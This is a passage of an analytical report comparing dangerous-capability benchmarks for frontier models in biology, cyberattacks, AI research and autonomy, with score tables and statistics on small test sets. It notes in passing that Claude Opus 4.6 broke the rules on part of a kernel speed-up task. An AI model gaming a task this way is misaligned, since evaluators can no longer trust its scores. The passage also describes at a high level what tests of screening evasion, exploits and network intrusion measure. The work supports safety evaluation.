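Jin and colleagues also measured how well each model resisted pressure to help and how usable its answers were when it helped. The correlations among knowledge, resistance and usability were only 0.33 to 0.56, and with 12 models these estimates are uncertain. Multiple-choice questions also leave out most of what planning involves, such as deciding what to do first, noticing that a step has failed, and keeping a long procedure consistent. They don't require a person to carry out the model's advice by hand either.

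### LAB-Bench and LABBench2

LAB-Bench, from 2024, was designed to be closer to research work, with multiple-choice questions about short laboratory and analysis tasks. Models quickly caught up with this kind of test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, cite a 2025 analysis by Justen in which frontier models outperformed experts on benchmarks of protocol development, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. A test can't give a frontier developer much warning if models normally score at expert level on it.

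*LABBench2* (2026) introduces a harder successor to LAB-Bench. It reports accuracy 26% to 46% lower than on the matching parts of the original, depending on the model. The new version requires open-ended answers, and some tasks require the model to search for information or work with files. Because both the format and the tasks changed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the old score came from having answer options to choose from.

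The change leaves more room to measure improvement in strong models, but early checkpoints may score near zero because they can't yet search or handle files. A person also has to grade the open answers or check a model's grading. It makes sense to start running LABBench2 in post-training and to record scores with and without tools separately, as the LABBench2 paper does. Otherwise, a gain from learning to use a search engine could be mistaken for a gain in biology knowledge.

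### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, tests the ability to solve problems in the laboratory. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Human experts score 22.1% on average. Guessing on an ordinary four-option test would score 25%, so the VCT's format presumably makes answers harder to guess.

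Published counts of the questions differ. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* gives 322, while Reflection AI counts 279, of which 172 need images. Developers should check that two scores come from the same set of questions before comparing them. Reflection AI puts the expert average on the text-only questions at 21.1%. Developers could in principle start running these questions during pretraining, but the rest have to wait until the model can process images.

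In a July 2026 system card, Anthropic reported VCT scores of 59% for Claude Opus 5, 56% for Mythos 5, 47% for Opus 4.8 and 45% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic still uses the expert average as its threshold for a notable result, and all four models score more than twice that. A developer of frontier models would have to set a much higher alert level to get any further warning from VCT.

Progress on VCT has also been less steady than these scores suggest. TakeOverBench lists 48% for the older Claude Opus 4.5, slightly above Opus 4.8's score. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model 57.4%, slightly above the score of its successor, Mythos 5. Either virology ability hardly grew between these releases or the test did not detect the growth. The test has only about 300 questions, so chance could easily produce gaps of one or two points.

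The test's ranking of the strongest models may also be wrong. Opus 5 scored three points higher than Mythos 5, but Anthropic judges Mythos 5 more capable in biology, partly because of an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a protein-design campaign. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early checkpoint of Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work in both of its attempts, producing 17 unranked designs in one and none in the other. Three runs are very few, and the checkpoint was not the final model, but VCT could not have revealed this weakness because none of its questions requires hours of independent work.

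### Long virology tasks and DNA screening

Anthropic uses two long-form virology tasks, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, in which a model works through on paper the steps of acquiring a dangerous virus. The company considers an overall score above 0.80 notable. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one task and 0.872 on the other.

The first result is too close to the mark to mean much, especially as Anthropic reported the highest score from any checkpoint on its biological tests. The tasks are also nearly saturated for a frontier developer, since the models in the Mythos Preview card scored between 0.79 and 1.00 on them (*Section 2*). They could still help a developer whose models score well below 0.80. They are useful only late in training, when a model can carry out a job with many steps.

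Companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences. SecureBio's screening test measures whether a model can design fragments that get past this screening and would still assemble into working genetic material. The test covers ten pathogens and several screening methods. Anthropic sets a low-concern mark at evading at least one method for all ten pathogens and a high-concern mark at evading every method for at least one pathogen.

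Opus 5 succeeded against at least one method for 7 of the 10 pathogens, about the same as Opus 4.8, though the confidence interval is very wide with only ten targets. This result is below the low-concern mark. But a model could reach the high-concern mark with a single pathogen while failing on the other nine, so developers who use this test should track whether that happens as well as the count out of ten.

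Anthropic is unsure what the differences mean, because the grading method makes some criteria vary between models and a better score may not carry over to evading real screening. This makes the test a poor choice for tracking a training run, though a sudden success against every method would still be a good reason to call in experts.

### Designing biological sequences

The tests above mostly concern known weapons. To assess the risk of new ones, Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on two tests in which a model predicts how biological sequences will behave or designs sequences to behave in a certain way. Both use unpublished data, so a model can't have seen the answers in training.

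In the first task, the model gets a set of RNA sequences with a measured score for each, and must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno has given the task to 57 people since 2018, most of them strong specialists in machine learning for biology, who had two to three hours. Each model got eight attempts, with up to two hours of tool use per attempt. Opus 5 beat the 75th percentile of the participants on both prediction and design, but on average it did not beat the best of them.

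Anthropic originally reported the accuracy of predictions over all sequences and the score of the single best design. It has since found that accuracy on the top 5% of sequences and the median score of all designs better separate its recent models. A developer can sometimes increase the signal in a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio by scoring the same answers differently. Results also depend on the test conditions. When the models could study eight graded attempts by an earlier model, Opus 5 fell slightly behind Mythos 5 on all but one measure.

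In the second test, the model estimates whether each of 1,000 altered protein shells from a harmless virus used in gene therapy will assemble correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5. Anthropic's threshold is the score of an existing protein model, and Opus 5 exceeded that score. The full test has five conditions with eight attempts each, and each attempt can use up to 24 hours on a GPU, for a maximum of 960 GPU-hours. Running only the condition the threshold applies to would cut this to 192. Anthropic describes success on either test as necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological threats, so both are reasonable early indicators for frontier models.

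All five of these Anthropic tests are biological. For chemical weapons, the company ran no dedicated expert probing of Opus 5 and relied on monitoring and on classifiers that block dangerous content. WMDP's chemistry questions are the obvious easy-to-run substitute during pretraining, but O'Brien and colleagues checked only the biology questions for shortcuts. A developer should run the same checks on the chemistry questions before trusting their scores.

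### The 2025 laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial that CSIS cites to test whether models that do well on such benchmarks help beginners. From June to August 2025, 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use frontier AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The team had chosen the models for their scores on VCT and other biology benchmarks and ran them without safety classifiers.

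The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant (P = 0.759).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates it observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered people's chances or more than doubled them.

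Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked across the later tasks, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the AI group. In a pooled analysis added after the trial, the team estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

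Hong and colleagues suggest why high benchmark scores did not lead to more success. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling techniques are easier to learn by watching. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image. But those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

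The trial shows that a score above the expert average doesn't mean novices can do the work. Such a score therefore can't prove that a model has crossed a capability threshold, but it could serve as an alert level.

The trial can't show whether models with higher benchmark scores help people more, because participants could switch freely among models and no group was restricted to weaker ones. A better check would compare groups whose models have clearly different scores. *Section 2* describes a small step toward this, a virology trial in which participants averaged 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also scored higher on VCT, but one pair of models is not enough to validate a benchmark.

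The results are also weak evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. Developers could not repeat an eight-week trial for each checkpoint either. By the time the results came out, six months after the last session, newer models had replaced most of those the participants used.

### Verdicts

Dashes in the table mark missing figures. The costs given in words, and the stages for every test except WMDP, are estimates based on the format.

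| Test | Items and format | Chance | Human baseline | Recent score | Cost | When it can show change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 1,273, four options | 25% | — | 72% (Llama 3.1 8B) | Very low | Pretraining | Use only for comparison with older results |
| WMDP-Bio Robust | 868, four options | 25% | — | 65% (Llama 3.1 8B) | Very low | Pretraining, once the model can choose letters | Good second test |
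| WMDP-Bio Verified Cloze | 1,076, options hidden | 25% | — | 46% (Llama 3.1 8B) | Very low | Pretraining | First choice for pretraining |
| LAB-Bench | Multiple choice | — | — | — | Low | Late pretraining | Too easy for frontier models |
| LABBench2 | Open answers, some with files or search | Near 0 | — | 26–46% below LAB-Bench | Medium | Post-training | Promising, but report tool use separately |
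| VCT | 279 or 322, most with images | Probably below 25% | 22.1% | 59% (Opus 5) | Low | Post-training, perhaps earlier for text | Useful with a much higher alert level |
| Long-form virology | 2 tasks with many steps | Near 0 | — | 0.802 and 0.872 (Opus 5) | High | Late post-training | Only for models well below 0.80 |
| DNA screening | 10 pathogens, several methods | Near 0 | — | 7 of 10 (Opus 5) | High | Late post-training | A reason to call experts, not a measure of progress |
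| RNA design | 1 task, 8 attempts | 0 for prediction | 57 specialists | Above their 75th percentile (Opus 5) | Up to 16 hours of tool use | Late post-training | Good for frontier models |
| Protein-shell prediction | 1,000 sequences, 5 conditions | 0.5 | — | Above the protein model (Opus 5) | Up to 960 GPU-hours | Late post-training | Run one condition, at a few checkpoints |

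## Benchmarks for cyberattacks, AI research and autonomous work

Most biology tests measure only what a model knows or can plan, because a person has to do the laboratory work. In a cyber test, the model can carry out the attack itself, against real software or a simulated company network. In a test of AI research, it can write the code and run the experiments. These tests are therefore closer to the harm people fear, but they cost more, often have few tasks, and give results that vary between attempts.

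### How agent tests work

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line, over many steps. The scaffold gives the model the task, runs each command it writes and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. An attempt ends when the model submits an answer or runs out of time, turns or tokens. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on turning software flaws into working attacks, recorded an average of 375 model calls per task for GPT-5.5. Base models can rarely sustain such long sequences of steps, so most agent tests are useful only in post-training.

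Long tasks magnify small changes in ability. Suppose a task has 32 steps and failing any step ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 3% of attempts. At 95% it finishes 19%, and at 98% it finishes 52%. Real agents can often go back and fix a mistake, which weakens the effect, but success on whole tasks can still jump while the underlying skills improve slowly.

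Two attempts by the same model can end differently, because it generates text partly at random and an early choice can change its later steps. Developers therefore run each task several times. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, while pass@30 is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in 30 attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 independent attempts.

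Pass@30 is a reasonable measure of what a patient attacker could get from a model, but it nears its maximum early. If the chance of success per attempt rises from 10% to 50%, pass@1 rises by 40 points and pass@30 by only 4. Pass@1 averaged over several attempts is therefore better for tracking a model during training.

### What general benchmarks leave out

Developers can't get this information from the general benchmarks they already run. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify all 194,955 questions in six of these benchmarks, including MMLU, by the capabilities listed in the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. The model assigned 31 questions to offensive cyber capability, about one in 6,300, and 5 to autonomy. It found none on automated AI research, self-replication or evading human oversight.

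The exact counts are less reliable than they look. Human experts checked the classification on 597 questions, but if cyber questions are as rare as the count suggests, a sample of that size would contain 0.1 of them on average, so the experts probably checked none. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding benchmarks, and none of the six benchmarks they included was designed to measure dangerous capabilities, although such tests already existed. Their result is good evidence that general benchmarks are no substitute for specialised ones, but it doesn't show that specialised ones didn't exist.

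Researchers have added many cyber tests since then. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) combines five categories of task, including contests in which agents attack other systems while defending their own. *PACEbench* has four kinds of scenario, from a single flaw to chains of flaws and systems with defences. Wang and colleagues' benchmark has 898 tasks. They list four earlier benchmarks that include exploitation (turning a flaw into an attack), and none has more than 200 tasks.

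Public tests of long autonomous work have expanded less. The September 2026 framework by Jin and colleagues excludes such work and covers cyber capabilities only in a pilot with three models.

### Did Claude Opus 4.6 saturate the cyber benchmarks?

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from four hacking competitions. To solve each challenge, a model has to find a hidden string, which proves that it has broken in. CyberGym contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. For each flaw, the model has to write an input that triggers it, usually crashing the program.

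In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% on Cybench at pass@30 and 66% on CyberGym at pass@1. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its cyber benchmarks to track progress.

That was right for Cybench. The model's pass@1 was 93%, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 challenges, so the missing 7 points equal between two and three challenges. Cybench can still help developers whose models score well below this level.

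Public trackers are a poor guide to how much room a benchmark has left to measure improvement. In April 2026, TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* still listed Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% as the best score on Cybench, two months after Anthropic had published a score of 93%. A developer who relied on the tracker would have picked a benchmark that was already saturated.

The model's 66% score on CyberGym leaves about 500 flaws that it failed to reproduce. With so many tasks in the benchmark, the standard error is only about 1.2 points, so even a modest improvement would have been detectable. The score could be close to a practical maximum if most of the remaining tasks were broken, but Anthropic offered no evidence of that.

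Later events also suggest that CyberGym scores still had room to rise. In July, Anthropic dropped the benchmark because the best models could score at or near the maximum. If that is correct, scores rose by roughly 30 points in the months after the company said its benchmarks could not track progress.

Anthropic's better argument was that it had found abilities in internal tests of Claude Opus 4.6 that the benchmarks did not capture, including some it had expected only later. Crashing a program is an early step in an attack, and a model can become very good at it without being able to take control of anything. In February, CyberGym could still measure progress at triggering flaws, but not at the more dangerous steps that follow.

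### From a crash to a working attack

By July, Anthropic was using five other tests, including ExploitGym and ExploitBench. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) breaks an attack into stages and tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the vulnerable code and the patch that fixed it, and can earn up to 16 marks, called flags, in five tiers. The lowest tier requires only that the model's input reach the faulty code, and the highest requires full control over what the program runs.

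Programs check every flag by running the attack, so no person or AI model has to judge the result. Each check uses new random values, which prevents a model from passing by printing an answer it saw earlier.

The tiers matter because models tend to reach the lower ones but not the higher ones. In May 2026, Lee and Brumley found that the eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got as far as redirecting the program's execution, and it did so for only one flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, achieved full control on 18 of the 41 flaws.

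The remaining tests in Anthropic's set are CyScenarioBench, which covers attacks with several stages, and two of its own making. In OSS-Fuzz, a model looks for unknown flaws in about 830 entry points to open-source software. In Firefox 147, it tries to turn crashes in an old version of the browser's JavaScript engine into full attacks. Anthropic gives these scores:

| Measure | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
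|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average flags per attempt | 4.18 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench, full attacks in 410 attempts | 0 | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz, entry points with any progress | — | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full attacks | — | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, full attacks in 250 attempts | — | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| CyScenarioBench, success rate | 3.3% | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

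The flag averages come from runs in which the software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early. The 410 attempts include both these runs and runs without that prompt.

A developer needs to measure both partial progress and full attacks. Counting only full attacks would make Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 look almost equally harmless on ExploitBench, although the flags show a difference. Among the strongest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 made almost the same partial progress on OSS-Fuzz, but Mythos 5 produced three times as many full attacks. Mythos 5 already scores near the maximum on Firefox 147, so that benchmark has little room to measure further improvement.

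These scores don't include Astra, which OpenAI judged in September to have reached its Critical level in cyber. The strongest model is therefore probably closer to the maximum score than the table shows.

ExploitBench limits each attempt to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley argue that a time limit would penalise a model whose provider is slow that day, and a spending limit would penalise a model with high prices. These objections matter less when developers compare checkpoints of a single model. But turn limits can make that comparison uneven, because a later checkpoint may think for longer in each turn and so use more compute. Developers should therefore also record how many tokens each checkpoint uses.

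### ExploitGym's size and cost

ExploitGym covers more kinds of software, with 520 tasks on ordinary programs, 185 on V8 and 193 on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent gets an input that triggers a known flaw and has two hours to turn it into a working attack. With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. Wang and colleagues also tested four other models, none of which solved more than 15.

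A developer whose model is weaker than GPT-5.4 would see mostly failures. The strongest models still have plenty of room to improve. Results for the three kinds of software are worth reporting separately, because Mythos Preview was better overall but solved only 12 of the kernel tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 22.

To succeed, an agent must submit a secret string that it can reach only by running code without permission. A second AI agent then reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the first agent used the intended flaw or an easier one. This judge can only reject an attack that has already worked, so Lee and Brumley are a little unfair in describing the benchmark's result as pass-or-fail and measured by an AI judge.

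Anthropic had each model judge its own attempts. If a developer did this at every checkpoint, the score could change because the judge had become stricter or more lenient, so the developer should use one fixed model as the judge throughout training. Anthropic also ran 869 tasks rather than 898, so raw counts from the two sources are hard to compare.

Cost is the main obstacle to running ExploitGym often. Wang and colleagues estimate that each task costs an average of $21.76 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $34.55 with GPT-5.5, so one attempt at every task costs about $19,500 or $31,000, respectively. A developer running its own model pays less but still needs a lot of compute.

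Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, fewer than the 15 solved by its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It cost only $3.40 per task and spent an average of 14 minutes on each, compared with 67 minutes for Opus 4.6. The short, inexpensive attempts may mean that Opus 4.7 stopped early rather than that it was less able, so a developer who sees a drop like this should check how long the attempts lasted before concluding that the ability has fallen.

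### Attacks on whole networks

An attacker who wants to steal a company's data has to find a way through several machines, decide which routes are worth following and recover from dead ends. Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models, designed *CyScenarioBench* to test this kind of planning. It argues that older cyber benchmarks are becoming saturated and miss how the steps of a real campaign depend on each other. Irregular has a commercial interest in making this argument, but Opus 4.6's scores on Cybench support the claim about saturation.

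CyScenarioBench's scenarios draw on real incidents and run in simulated networks with monitoring and simulated employees. Irregular keeps them private, so models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Opus 4.8 earned only a third more flags than Sonnet 5 on ExploitBench but succeeded about seven times as often on CyScenarioBench, so the two tests probably measure different abilities. However, Anthropic ran only nine challenges, so one or two of them can account for much of a difference between models.

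The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built larger exercises called cyber ranges. The best known is The Last Ones, a simulated company network where the agent must steal data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. An agent that completes only part of the attack is scored on the milestones it reaches.

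Anthropic gave AISI access to early checkpoints of Claude Opus 5, so developers can use cyber ranges like The Last Ones before training ends. Opus 5 completed that range in 8 of 10 attempts. Ten full-length attempts would use a billion tokens and still cover only one network.

The strongest models are near the maximum on The Last Ones, and AISI has added a similar range, Doing Life, which has basic defences such as anti-virus software. No model AISI has tested has finished it, but Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23. On average, Opus 5 completed fewer steps than Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, so ranking the models by the furthest step each ever reached would have given the wrong order. A third range, Cooling Tower, is based on industrial control systems, and only Mythos Preview has completed it.

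AISI judges from these results that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly protected company networks if it already has access. The ranges have no active defenders and don't require the agent to choose a target or gain access on its own. AISI also expects more tokens to improve the results, so a score at 100 million tokens is not an upper limit.

### Tests of AI research

A model that can do AI research without people could speed up the development of more capable models so much that developers could not add safeguards in time. RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024 for METR, has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster. The best agents outperformed human experts on these tasks when both had two hours, but the experts did slightly better when both had eight. With only seven tasks, RE-Bench can detect large changes in ability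 but is poor at detecting small ones.

PaperBench, by Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), is closer to a research project. An agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and an AI judge grades the work on 8,316 points. The best agent scored 21% when the benchmark came out. The score is less precise than the number of points makes it look, because they all come from 20 papers and a mistake early in one of them can lose an agent many points at once.

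TakeOverBench also lists MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, with a score of 61% in April 2026. That score came from Gemini 3 Pro combined with a specialised research system, so it doesn't show what the model could do with an ordinary scaffold. RepliBench, also listed, measures skills that a model would need to copy itself and survive outside its developer's control, such as obtaining computing power. Its best listed score, 68% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 13 months old, which is too old to use for setting an alert level without first running a recent model.

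Anthropic built its own suite of tasks and tied the scores to hours of expert work. In the kernel task, for example, a model tries to speed up a low-level program. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speedup would take an expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40 hours. It used the suite to conclude that a model had not crossed its AI research threshold.

In February, Anthropic called most of these tests saturated and said it would discontinue them. It nevertheless reported some of them again in July, for comparison:

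| Task | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Expert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel task, best speed-up | 190× | 372× | 431× | 449× | 300× (40 hours) |
| Training a small language model, average speed-up | 34× | 51× | 70× | 69× | 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Writing a compiler, complex tests passed | 65.8% | 70.4% | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90% (40 hours) |
| Forecasting, lowest error | 5.86 | 4.78 | 4.51 | 5.68 | 5.3 (40 hours) |

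A developer can still use a task to track progress after it can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, provided its score has no upper limit. The speed-ups kept growing after February, so a developer could measure them at several checkpoints, even though they don't show whether the model has reached a capability threshold.

Going from a 200-fold to a 300-fold speed-up corresponds to five times as much expert work, so the scores are not proportional to effort. For most of the suite, Anthropic reported the best of 30 attempts, which is partly luck. Opus 4.6 broke the rules in two parts of a kernel test, so someone has to read the attempts behind an unusually high score.

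### METR's time horizon

A benchmark score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks are. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR starts with tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times skilled people on many of them and estimates the rest. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

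$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-\beta\,(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)\right]}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the exponent is zero, so the chance is one half. The fitted values of $h$ and $\beta$ are those that make the observed results most likely.

Suppose the fit gives a horizon of 4 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6. The model should then succeed on about 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. It is far from reliable on four-hour tasks, where it should succeed about half the time. The curve predicts a success rate of 80% only at a task length of about 48 minutes.

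Time horizons are useful for tracking because they cover a wide range of ability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. If all the tasks had been the same length, GPT-4 would have scored near zero or Claude Opus 4.5 near 100%. Results also depend on how METR fits the curve. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so a developer should use the same version of the method for every checkpoint.

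Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so the method has few tasks that can measure the most capable models. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half requires tasks both shorter and longer than that length. If a model solves nearly everything shorter than 16 hours, the estimate depends mostly on those five tasks.

In a simplified case, all five tasks take the same time, $\beta$ is fixed at 0.6, and the horizon is estimated from these tasks alone. If the model solves two, the estimated horizon is about 0.6 times the task length. If it solves three, the estimate is 1.6 times the task length, so one more solved task raises it by a factor of about 2.5. If the model solves all five, the fit sets no upper limit on the horizon.

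METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks. A frontier developer would therefore need to add longer tasks before using the time horizon to track a new training run. For a model with a horizon of an hour or two, the existing suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. The time horizon measures general autonomy rather than any particular harm, so it can supplement a cyber test but not replace one.

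### Staff surveys and research speed

Anthropic surveyed 16 employees in February because its task scores could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the AI research threshold. The final result was that none thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. At first, however, 3 said that it probably could with three months of tool improvements, and 2 said that it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and found that each had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It does not describe similar follow-up with the 11 who had said no, so the procedure as described could only reduce the number of employees who said yes.

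The same employees' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Estimates that vary this much can't measure the improvement from one checkpoint to the next.

By July, Anthropic based its decision mainly on two questions about actual work: whether the model could substitute for its research staff, and whether AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. After using Opus 5 extensively in its own research, it answered no to both. It also combined 40 benchmarks into a single index, on which Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5 runs from 158.0 to 167.3, so the 0.8-point difference does not establish which model is stronger.

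Research speed is a more direct measure of what Anthropic fears than how much a model speeds up a small program. But it comes too late to serve as a warning during training, because staff have to work with a model for some time before the effect shows. It also can't be traced to a particular checkpoint when people use several models and tools at once. Anthropic withholds some of these measurements for competitive reasons, so outsiders can check little. A developer should therefore use task scores to decide when to investigate further, and surveys and research speed to judge what it finds.

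### Verdicts

The first table lists tests that a developer can afford to run at many post-training checkpoints. For frontier models, ExploitBench is the best choice. One attempt at each of its 41 flaws is enough for frequent checks, because even failed attempts earn flags. The developer can run all five attempts at a few important checkpoints. Developers with weaker models have more tests to choose from. Costs given in words are estimates based on each test's format, and the useful ranges are judgements based on the scores above.

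| Test for many checkpoints | Tasks and length | Grading | Recent score | Cost per checkpoint | Useful range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 flaws, up to 300 turns each | Automatic, up to 16 flags | 10.8 flags (Mythos 5) | Medium for 41 attempts, high for 205 | Sonnet 5 to somewhat above Mythos 5 | First choice for frontier cyber |
| Cybench | 40 short challenges | Automatic, hidden string | 93% pass@1 (Opus 4.6) | Low | Below Opus 4.5 | Only for weaker models |
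| CyberGym | 1,507 flaws | Automatic, mostly crashes | 66% in February (Opus 4.6), near the maximum by July | Medium with a fixed sample | Up to about Opus 4.6 | Good for weaker models, but says little about full attacks |
| Anthropic's speed-up tasks | A few programs, hours of expert work | Automatic, measured speed | 449× on the kernel task (Opus 5) | Medium with a few attempts each | No upper limit | Worth copying, with checks for rule-breaking |

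The second table lists tests to run at a few checkpoints, such as at the start and end of a major stage of reinforcement learning, or when the score on a cheaper test reaches its alert level.

| Test for a few checkpoints | Tasks and length | Grading | Recent score | Cost per checkpoint | Useful range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | 898 flaws, two hours each | Automatic, then an AI judge | 157 solved (Mythos Preview) | About $20,000–31,000 at public prices | GPT-5.4 and above | Best for breadth, with one fixed judge |
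| CyScenarioBench | 9 challenges in Anthropic's subset, many stages | Success rate | 47.0% (Mythos 5) | High | Opus 4.8 and above | Good test of planning, but very few tasks |
| The Last Ones | One network, 32 steps | Milestones | 8 of 10 attempts (Opus 5) | Up to a billion tokens for ten attempts | Below Opus 5 | Frontier developers need a harder range as well |
| RE-Bench | 7 tasks, eight hours for experts | Automatic score | — | High | Up to about a day of expert work | Shows only large changes |
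| PaperBench | 20 papers | AI judge, 8,316 points | 21% at release in 2025 | High | Needs a fresh run on a recent model | Useful if the judge stays fixed |
| METR's time horizon | 228 tasks, a few of 16 hours or more | Success or failure, then a fitted curve | At least 16 hours (Mythos Preview) | High | Minutes to about 16 hours | Best general measure of autonomy below its upper limit |

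## Small test sets and the changes they can detect

Many of the tests closest to real harm are small, with about 40 tasks or even a single simulated network. On such tests, a score can rise by 20 points between two checkpoints even if the model has not improved. Anyone choosing a benchmark therefore needs to know, before training begins, the smallest change it can detect.

### Three sources of error

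A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks its designers could have written. A different set of 40 hacking challenges might be easier, and the same model would then score higher. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a large, unseen pool, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool.

Random variation in a model's attempts also changes its score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times each on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Scores from identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. On one task, two attempts began with the same 93 tokens, but then one searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded.

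The third source is drift, the fluctuation of the model itself between neighbouring checkpoints, which Heineman and colleagues measured.

When two checkpoints are tested on the same tasks, the error from the choice of tasks mostly cancels out of the difference between their scores, because an easy set raises both. It cancels completely only if training changed the model's chance of success by the same amount on every task. Drift and random variation between attempts don't cancel, because they affect each checkpoint separately.

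This cancelling can make a benchmark look more precise than it is. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a curve of scores over a training run doesn't show the error from the choice of tasks, because every checkpoint is tested on the same ones. A smooth curve is good evidence of performance on those tasks but may be weaker evidence of the ability they are meant to measure.

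### The standard error of a score

If each task counts as solved or failed, the standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ independent tasks is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks and attempts each once. The standard error of its score is $\sqrt{0.25/40}$, or 7.9 percentage points. The difference between two such checkpoints' scores includes the error in both, so its standard error is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 11.2 points.

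The usual convention is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and to require an 80% chance of detecting a real change (80% power). To meet both requirements, the true difference has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which is about 31 points here. A real improvement of ten points would go undetected about six times out of seven. With 1,000 such tasks, the detectable difference falls to about 6 points.

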